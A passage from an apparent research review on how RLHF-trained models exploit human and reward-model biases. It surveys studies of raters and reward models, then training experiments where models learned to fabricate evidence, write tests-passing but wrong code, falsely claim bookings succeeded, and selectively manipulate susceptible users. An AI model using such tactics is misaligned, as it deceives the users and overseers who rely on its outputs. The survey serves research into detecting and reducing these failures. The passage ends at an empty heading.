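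*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained a small model on part of the data from each study and tested it on the rest. When the researchers withheld a quarter of the experimental conditions, training improved the model's estimates of the distribution of people's answers by 71 per cent. The model generalised less well to questions it had not seen people answer. This pattern favours a developer who wants to forecast exploits from past ratings, because raters always answer roughly the same question (which response is better) while the responses change.

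Forecasts about individuals remain poor. Binz and colleagues (2026) added participants' age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the transcripts, but the models' predictions hardly changed. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI agents modelled on particular people, did not reproduce those people's views. Poor individual forecasts matter less when developers train one model on many raters' pooled judgements than when a model learns from a single user.

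### Biases that affect how people judge text

Most entries in a bias catalogue concern money, risk or habit and have no obvious connection to how people rate answers. Four are directly relevant, and psychologists have tested each of them on people judging statements, advice or essays.

People tend to mistake *fluency*, the ease with which they take in information, for truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed that readers were more likely to call statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when they were printed in colours that were easy to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh similarly found in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000) that people judged rhyming proverbs more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a proverb's poetry from its content,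 so instructions to raters might reduce this weakness.

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone had people compare two financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than their own record justified. More people preferred this overconfident adviser, even though they could see how the stocks had performed.

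A *halo effect* occurs when a good impression of one quality improves judgements of another. In *Beauty Is Talent* (Landy and Sigall, 1974), male students graded a good or poor version of an essay, and gave higher marks when the photograph of its supposed author showed an attractive woman. The effect was strongest for the poor version. If polish works the same way for an AI's answers, it will raise ratings most where the content is weakest, which is also where an exploit does most harm.

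*Confirmation* means favouring evidence for what one already believes. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one on each side. Supporters and opponents both found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite research suggesting that the bias is emotional as well as intellectual. In this research, people gave up money to see information that fitted a stereotype, and seeing it activated reward-related areas of the brain.

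Together, these entries describe a plausible form of flattery, an answer that is easy to read, sounds confident, looks professional and agrees with the reader. Someone could have written this description decades before RLHF existed. It covers general classes of exploit and several specific features, but a developer cannot use it to predict which features a given training run will strengthen.

One reason is that different entries can favour different answers. In the ten-per-cent example, answer A appeals to confirmation bias, while answer B could appeal to raters' preference for confidence if it stated the correction firmly. If agreement is worth 0.5 in log-odds to raters and a firm tone is worth 0.3, a hesitant answer that accepts the myth beats a firm correction by 0.2, and training that has to choose between them will favour the myth. If the two values were swapped, training would favour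 the correction, even though the catalogue would be the same.

Entries in a bias catalogue can also contradict each other. The fluency effect implies that raters will prefer plain language. Yet in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant remarks about the brain made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts, but not to experts. A forecaster with only the catalogue could find support for predicting either simpler or more technical answers.

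Interactions also make prediction harder, because the effect of one cue may depend on another cue or on what the rater knows. In Tenney and colleagues' *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), people believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that each had made a mistake, and then they found the confident witness less credible. A confident tone could therefore raise approval among raters who cannot check an answer and lower it among raters who catch an error.

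Even a cue that always helps may have a different value in combination with others than alone. If agreement and firmness are worth 0.5 and 0.3 separately but 1.2 together, the extra 0.4 multiplies the odds of the combination by a further 7.4 at β = 5. Ten cues form 45 pairs, each with a possible interaction, and published experiments have usually measured one cue at a time on a task other than rating answers. A developer who wants these numbers has to estimate them from raters' comparisons.

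## Preference data: what raters and reward models reward besides quality

Developers train reward models on raters' comparisons of responses, so these comparisons are the most direct evidence a forecaster has of what training will strengthen. Researchers use two study designs to estimate how much a feature such as length or a firm tone increases raters' approval of a response, and the two designs can produce opposite results.

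### Two ways to value a feature

In the regression design, researchers take existing comparisons, label every response for a list of features, and fit a formula that predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they show it equally. Each fitted a is the feature's value in log-odds, the unit needed to forecast training. The design can cover thousands of real comparisons and many features at once, but it cannot establish cause. If knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms, raters who reward knowledge will seem to reward jargon, unless knowledge is also included as a feature.

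In the altered-pair design, researchers rewrite a response to change one feature and ask people which version they prefer. Any preference must come from the rewriting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model add a feature to a response and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared these two rewritten versions, so any traces of machine rewriting should appear in both.

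The two kinds of evidence conflict in their data on jargon. In 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none, which implies that they mildly like it. In pairs altered to differ in jargon, people preferred the version with more of it only 20.9 per cent of the time, which implies a strong dislike. The questions and the raters differed between the two datasets, which may explain part of the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

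A forecaster needs both figures. Altered pairs show what people reward, but a reward model learns from the ordinary comparisons, including their misleading correlations. It can therefore learn to score jargon highly even if people prefer answers without it.

### Early measurements of agreement, tone and length

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied the regression design to 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features. The fitted regression correctly predicted raters' choices in new pairs 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

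Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But under the two-answer formula used earlier, even a preference of 56 to 44 would raise a behaviour's frequency from 20 to more than 45 per cent at β = 5.

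Sharma and colleagues also compared pairs of written answers to 266 misconceptions. One answer agreed with the user's mistake, and to make it as persuasive as possible, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconceptions were harder.

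The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It scored the flattering answer above a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and less often on the others. The crowd workers had not written the prompts and did not necessarily share the mistaken belief, so the experiment mainly measured whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood, and is weaker evidence of how much users enjoy agreement.

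For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer in a cautious tone, an assertive tone or their normal one. Crowd workers who did not see these instructions marked the answers for errors, and the researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

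| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and the workers found the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they missed about 43 per cent of the wrong answers in the cautious style and 91 per cent in the assertive style. They had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so access to the right information was evidently not enough. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large and is what one would expect from the confidence heuristic.

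Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, because people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

Length had the largest effect on training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions, upvotes on StackExchange, and machine-made comparisons of conversations. On the human comparisons, training more than doubled the average answer, from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 per cent of the gain in score remained, so the rest came from writing more. The remaining share was 27 per cent for the conversations and 53 per cent for StackExchange.

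Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on length. AI judges, standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting model to the original 56 per cent of the time on the general questions, compared with 58 per cent for a model trained with the full reward model. They acknowledge that the AI judges may themselves favour length.

Human raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little about the answers apart from their length.

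### Adjusting chatbot rankings for style

Public chatbot rankings also reward features other than quality, such as style and length. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. In 2024 its operators published a method for separating style from substance. AlpacaEval ranks models using an AI judge, and that same year Dubois and colleagues published a version that controls for answer length.

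The Arena adjusts its ratings with a regression that adds differences in length and formatting, such as lists and headings, to the Bradley–Terry formula alongside each model's strength. Suppose one model wins 60 per cent of its votes against another, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.25 of that. The adjusted difference is 0.16, which corresponds to winning 54 per cent of the time.

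Like any regression on existing votes, the adjustment can overcorrect. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and the formula attributes part of that advantage to style. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive, as we would expect if raters valued content rather than length.

### Comparing people with reward models

Altered pairs can separate the two explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each of five features and had three people judge each pair. They scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset. The table shows how often the people and the reward models favoured the version with more of the feature.

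| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| List formatting | about 90% | 90% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people |
| Vagueness | much less than reward models | about 61% |

People disliked padding, which suggests that raters in 2023 had rewarded long answers mostly for their content. The reward models still scored padded answers higher. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, but the differences for length and jargon are about 26 points.

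Both groups overwhelmingly preferred lists. In the training data, raters had chosen the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other response had none. A forecaster could have predicted the spread of bullet points from either kind of evidence. It is less clear whether this is an exploit, because a list can make an answer easier to use.

People preferred the flattering version only about half the time, although the rewriting was mild and the judges did not necessarily hold the opinions it flattered. The reward models preferred it about as often on average, but they disagreed with the human majority on 41 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if their choices were unrelated. The reward models had matched how often people prefer flattery without learning much about which flattering answers people like.

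When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the pairs directly, they chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with judges like these would reward flattery more, even though human weaknesses had not changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of these biases by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled answer is labelled as worse. The preference for vagueness fell by 30 percentage points and the preference for jargon by 26. The training did not bring the models' scores for flattery closer to people's judgements.

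### Newer reward models and the reward for confidence

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, and then with a correct one lengthened to about 480. Lengthening the correct answer made an older reward model more likely to choose it, but made several newer models less likely to, so they could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

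The length bias thus reversed within about three years, probably because of how developers selected their data. People's reading habits are unlikely to have changed much in that time. A forecast based on Singhal and colleagues' results would now be wrong about the direction of the bias in these reward models.

Leng and colleagues reported that reward models tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues later tested this on five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged, which rewards a model for leaving out the hedge even when its answer is wrong and a hedge is warranted.

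In a related test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. An ideal reward model would favour the high-confidence label for answers it can identify as correct and the low-confidence label for the rest. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the best reward model and about zero for the worst.

People probably contribute to this bias, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive answers. But the human evidence is mixed. As mentioned earlier, AI judges penalised uncertainty and human judges did not, which suggests that reward models may exaggerate whatever preference people have.

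Reward models also continue to reward agreement with mistaken users. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers tried to remove each bias by editing the reward model's internal activity. They calculated the average difference in that activity between, say, hedged and plain answers, and subtracted that component. This reduced the biases for length and hedging with little loss of accuracy. It failed for agreement, because every adjustment that made the reward models less likely to favor answers agreeing with users who were wrong had some other drawback, such as making them less likely to favor answers agreeing with users who were right. A user's opinion is often useful evidence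 about the answer, which makes this bias hard to isolate and a good candidate for any forecast of what reinforcement learning will exploit.

### Errors that belong to the reward model alone

These results let us roughly sort the features by whether they mislead people. Assertive tone and persuasive agreement can mislead people as well as reward models, so training that strengthens them teaches a model to exploit people. Padding, jargon and vagueness mislead mainly the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so new human ratings should reveal when a model has learned to use them.

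In the extreme case, a reward model can score gibberish above a sensible answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that scores highly. Their main target was a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark and that Fein and colleagues had also tested. In the most successful version, all 800 strings outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 points to GPT-5's 17.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point gap means raters would choose the gibberish practically every time.

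The search found particular patterns that the reward model scores too highly. The model does not give nonsense high scores in general, since random strings averaged −3.4. Zhang and colleagues did not collect human ratings, but people would clearly reject a story made of repeated code fragments.

Nobody could have predicted these strings by studying raters. Ordinary training is also unlikely to find them, because it penalizes the model for diverging from the base policy, a penalty that Zhang and colleagues removed.

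### Discounting comparisons that look biased

If researchers can recognise a biased comparison, they can also give it less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a number to the Bradley–Terry formula that represents rater consistency, written c here:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

When c is 1, this is the standard formula. When c is near zero, the rater's choice is close to a coin toss whatever the scores, so the comparison reveals almost nothing about them. Developers normally use one value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate value for each:

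c = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the choice loses influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls.

If k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that the judge rates as 80 per cent likely to be biased gets a c of 0.047, and one it rates as 20 per cent likely gets 0.95. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, each comparison affects the scores in proportion to its c. A single choice of the second kind would therefore outweigh three of the first, which have a combined weight of 0.14.

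Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. The larger of their two datasets covers about 30 biases, and each question has a correct option and a biased one. They simulated raters by marking the biased option as preferred in a set proportion of comparisons. They then used the resulting reward model to train a language model and measured how often it answered correctly. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time.

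| Biased choices per correct choice | Same c for all comparisons | Separate c for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle column, optimization amplified a consistent error. Raters were wrong three times out of four, and the model trained on their preferences was wrong 98 per cent of the time.

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent.

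A judge that shares the raters' bias could amplify it. If the two estimates in the illustration were swapped, the three biased choices would outweigh the sound one by 60 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Horter and colleagues' judge initially pointed in the wrong direction for some biases. They corrected it using 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias, but a developer may not have such examples for an open-ended task.

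They report that even ineffective judges did no further damage, but the unadjusted model was right only 1.8 per cent of the time, so it had almost no room to get worse. They also tested the method's tolerance for errors by adding random noise to the judge's estimates. This does not test for biases that the judge shares with raters, because those are not random. AI judges share some human biases, such as a preference for rich formatting and deference to experts. The method seems most useful for errors that the judge can recognise and raters cannot, like mistakes in probability, and least useful for flattery.

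### Using feature measurements to forecast training

Feature measurements allow more specific predictions than a bias catalogue. From them, a developer can learn that a particular reward model favours unhedged answers, sometimes with a value in log-odds. But the altered-pair studies usually report how often the answer with a given feature scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that scores padded answers higher in 60 per cent of pairs might do so by a tiny margin or a huge one, and how much training increases padding depends on that margin.

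The measurements cover only the features researchers thought to include. Sharma and colleagues' 23 features predicted choices about as well as a large reward model did, which suggests that a good list can capture most of what a reward model learns from ordinary responses. But Fein and colleagues found two biases that earlier studies of reward models had not described. Scores depended on the position of the correct answer in a list of options, and on how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

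Even when a feature is on the list, researchers may measure a form of it that the reward model does not favour. In the studies above, "sycophancy" variously meant matching the user's beliefs, adopting a warm and validating tone, and endorsing a wrong answer. A reward model could be neutral about one of these and strongly favour another. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy, and found that current work does not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

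A forecaster also has to know what the base policy does. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from various stages of training. Models with only pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. Most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user named an alternative. Comparisons of single answers, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, cannot measure this behaviour because only an objection triggers it.

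Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty that subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty had caused both changes.

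Reinforcement learning can make a feature more common without rewarding it directly, if that feature is correlated with a rewarded one in the base policy's responses. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are short and half are long, and that 80 per cent of the short ones sound certain but only 20 per cent of the long ones do. A length penalty that raises the share of short answers to 90 per cent also raises the share of certain-sounding answers from 50 to 74 per cent, although the score for certainty has not changed. A forecaster who checked only how the reward model scores certainty would have missed this increase.

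Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, because the set does not include the responses that the newly trained model will give. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected score, by training or by best-of-N selection, and tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published correction studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved elsewhere.

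## Training experiments: what models learned when optimized against human approval

Several groups have trained models to maximize human approval, or a stand-in for it, and examined what the models learned. We can ask whether each exploit they found was new or already visible in data about what raters reward.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A reward model was trained on their choices while the agent trained against it, and people kept comparing new clips as the agent improved. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human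 time.

OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

Even careful evaluators could make this mistake, because a flat picture from one camera does not show how far the hand is from the object. Bias catalogues do not list this problem, but someone who knew where the camera stood could have predicted it. Early rater data would probably not have revealed it, because the agent began by moving at random and would seldom have put its hand between the camera and the object. As with the silent log that Lang and colleagues analysed, raters had to guess at something they could not see.

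Collecting new human comparisons during training corrects some failures, but not the false grasp. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to extremely long rallies. People who saw those rallies could rate them lower. The false grasp looked right to the people judging it, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have strengthened it.

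### Arguments and programs that fool evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

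The researchers trained small models of about seven billion parameters on three signals. One reward model for the reading task imitated people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Another learned from about 39,000 general comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they first watched evaluators work, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

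New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
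|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on the reading task with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier.

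The evaluators' written comments and the outputs themselves show how the trained models misled people:

- **Invented evidence.** The models made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. One answer about academic publishing included fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.
- **Selective quotation.** The models also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.
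- **Consistent argument.** Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. Afterwards it kept to one side, and its errors in reasoning were harder to spot.
- **Programs that pass simple tests.** Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one.
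- **Code that is hard to read.** The trained model split its programs into fewer parts and used more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests. It also made fewer of the slips that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. Reinforcement learning therefore made wrong answers more convincing mainly when the reward was flawed.

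The researchers came close to predicting the programming exploit. They observed a weakness in a pilot study, wrote it as a rule, and trained a model that exploited it against people who were free to write different tests. This success was partly built in, because they rewarded the model for exploiting exactly that weakness. But the rule did not cover readability, so the tangled code was a new finding. On the reading task, rater data had already shown that people overlook errors in assertive answers, but had not identified the more specific tactic of fabricating evidence.

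### Truncated stories and a failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

On the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

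The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model the original researchers released already chose B in 88.5 per cent of cases.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A limit of 384 tokens cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The model's programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code and so contributed to the poor readability.

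The critics then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent.

They also restored the cuts while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story thus explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but not all of the decline they saw when they reran the original code. That decline must also have depended on the older model or on how it answered.

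Because of limited computing power, the critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They object that the original study does not show how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid annotators.

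Wen and colleagues replied that they restricted the information by design, because real evaluators do not have time to check a long document. They also pointed to an earlier study whose human judges did not see the full text of the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answered that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that the judges in the earlier study had other sources of information. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim that the models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, though they accept that what counts as intended is debatable.

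People with access to the full passage did approve more wrong answers after training. But a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read, so in three minutes they could read perhaps a fifth of it. The experiment therefore shows only that when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training makes wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry. The 24.1-point increase is not a fair estimate of RLHF's effect when the model can find the right answer.

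The theory described earlier explains why the missing story matters so much. If a reward model cannot check an argument, correct answers get no more reward on average than equally persuasive wrong ones, so training strengthens only persuasiveness. Once both models have the story, a correct answer can cite real support in the text, and accuracy starts to increase the reward. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the model can earn approval honestly, as well as how raters go wrong.

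However, being able to find the right answer does not always prevent the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on complete mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The model reached 77 per cent when trained on known answers, so it could have done better.

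Adding a critic, trained to persuade the judge that a solution was wrong, raised the peak to about 75 per cent and prevented the later decline. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. AI judges' preference for long answers was already well documented, so a forecaster could have predicted this exploit. Kenton and colleagues used no human raters, so their result shows how a model can exploit a weaker judge, but not how quickly this would happen with people.

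### Rating advice before seeing its consequences

Even a rater who reads every word may misjudge advice when rating it before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop. A chatbot sees a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer, who cannot see the table, has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks questions, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

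The researchers measured the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product is available for $400 scores 0.8.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and compared the chatbot's responses. When it judged conversations immediately, training steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The same pattern appeared in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

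The researchers address this by revealing a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. In the shop, the customer might learn that the new television does not meet the requirement. With this change, the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and both satisfaction and real benefit rose during training.

The remedy works because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects from the product, and the chatbot's words shape that expectation. The simulator generates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so a false claim cannot improve it. The simulator may be somewhat inaccurate, but false claims still don't help the chatbot as long as its words do not affect the errors. Liang and colleagues trained their models without human participants and then tested them on people online, who made better purchases and reported higher satisfaction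 when they used the chatbot trained on delayed ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern across several kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On a shopping benchmark, all four forms it measured became much more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8 per cent and empty rhetoric by 6.1 per cent. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by about 4 per cent each.

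The false claims about televisions exploit a familiar weakness, since people like good news and their ratings cannot reflect what they have not yet discovered. A forecaster who knew only when customers give their ratings could have predicted the direction of the change. Delaying ratings would probably reduce flattery less, because users may still enjoy it after learning the facts.

### Singling out susceptible users

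Users usually reveal much more about themselves in conversation than paid annotators do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated the users. After each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again.

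The experiment used four situations, in which users sought support for a harmful habit, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, requested a booking, or raised a political question. The model had already had safety training, and in most of these situations its behaviour was almost entirely harmless at first. When all users rewarded harmful answers, it learned to give them within a few rounds.

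For the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement of their habits, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The earlier formulas show why ratings averaged over all users would not predict this. Suppose encouragement has a reward gap of 1 among 2 per cent of users and −1 among the rest, and that the base policy gives it 1 per cent of the time. The average gap is −0.96, which suggests that encouragement will become rarer. But a model that can tell the groups apart responds to each gap separately. At β = 5, it encourages the susceptible users 60 per cent of the time and the others almost never. The overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.2 per cent, so a test on typical users would hardly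 detect the change.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the harmful behaviour. After training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse on them than before. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those data made up three quarters of the training set.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some situations but produced a new exploit in the booking task. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. Without the filter, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York given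 the weather.

The false booking was predictable from what the user could not see, but the diversion was a new tactic. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward the encouragement and political flattery, so these were not discoveries about people. They acknowledge that these ratings do not represent typical users and that some of the situations are unrealistic. They had also asked for background descriptions that hinted at gullibility, but they report that the exact difference between the groups did not matter.

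The experiment therefore cannot show how many real people would reward harmful answers, but it does show that a model can learn to give them even if only a small group rewards them, provided it can identify the group's members. Using paid annotators offers some protection, because a model that knows nothing about its rater can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection weakens when annotators write their own prompts. Developers who train directly on user feedback don't have it, and such feedback played a part in the 2025 GPT-4o update described in the next section.

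### Training for persuasion

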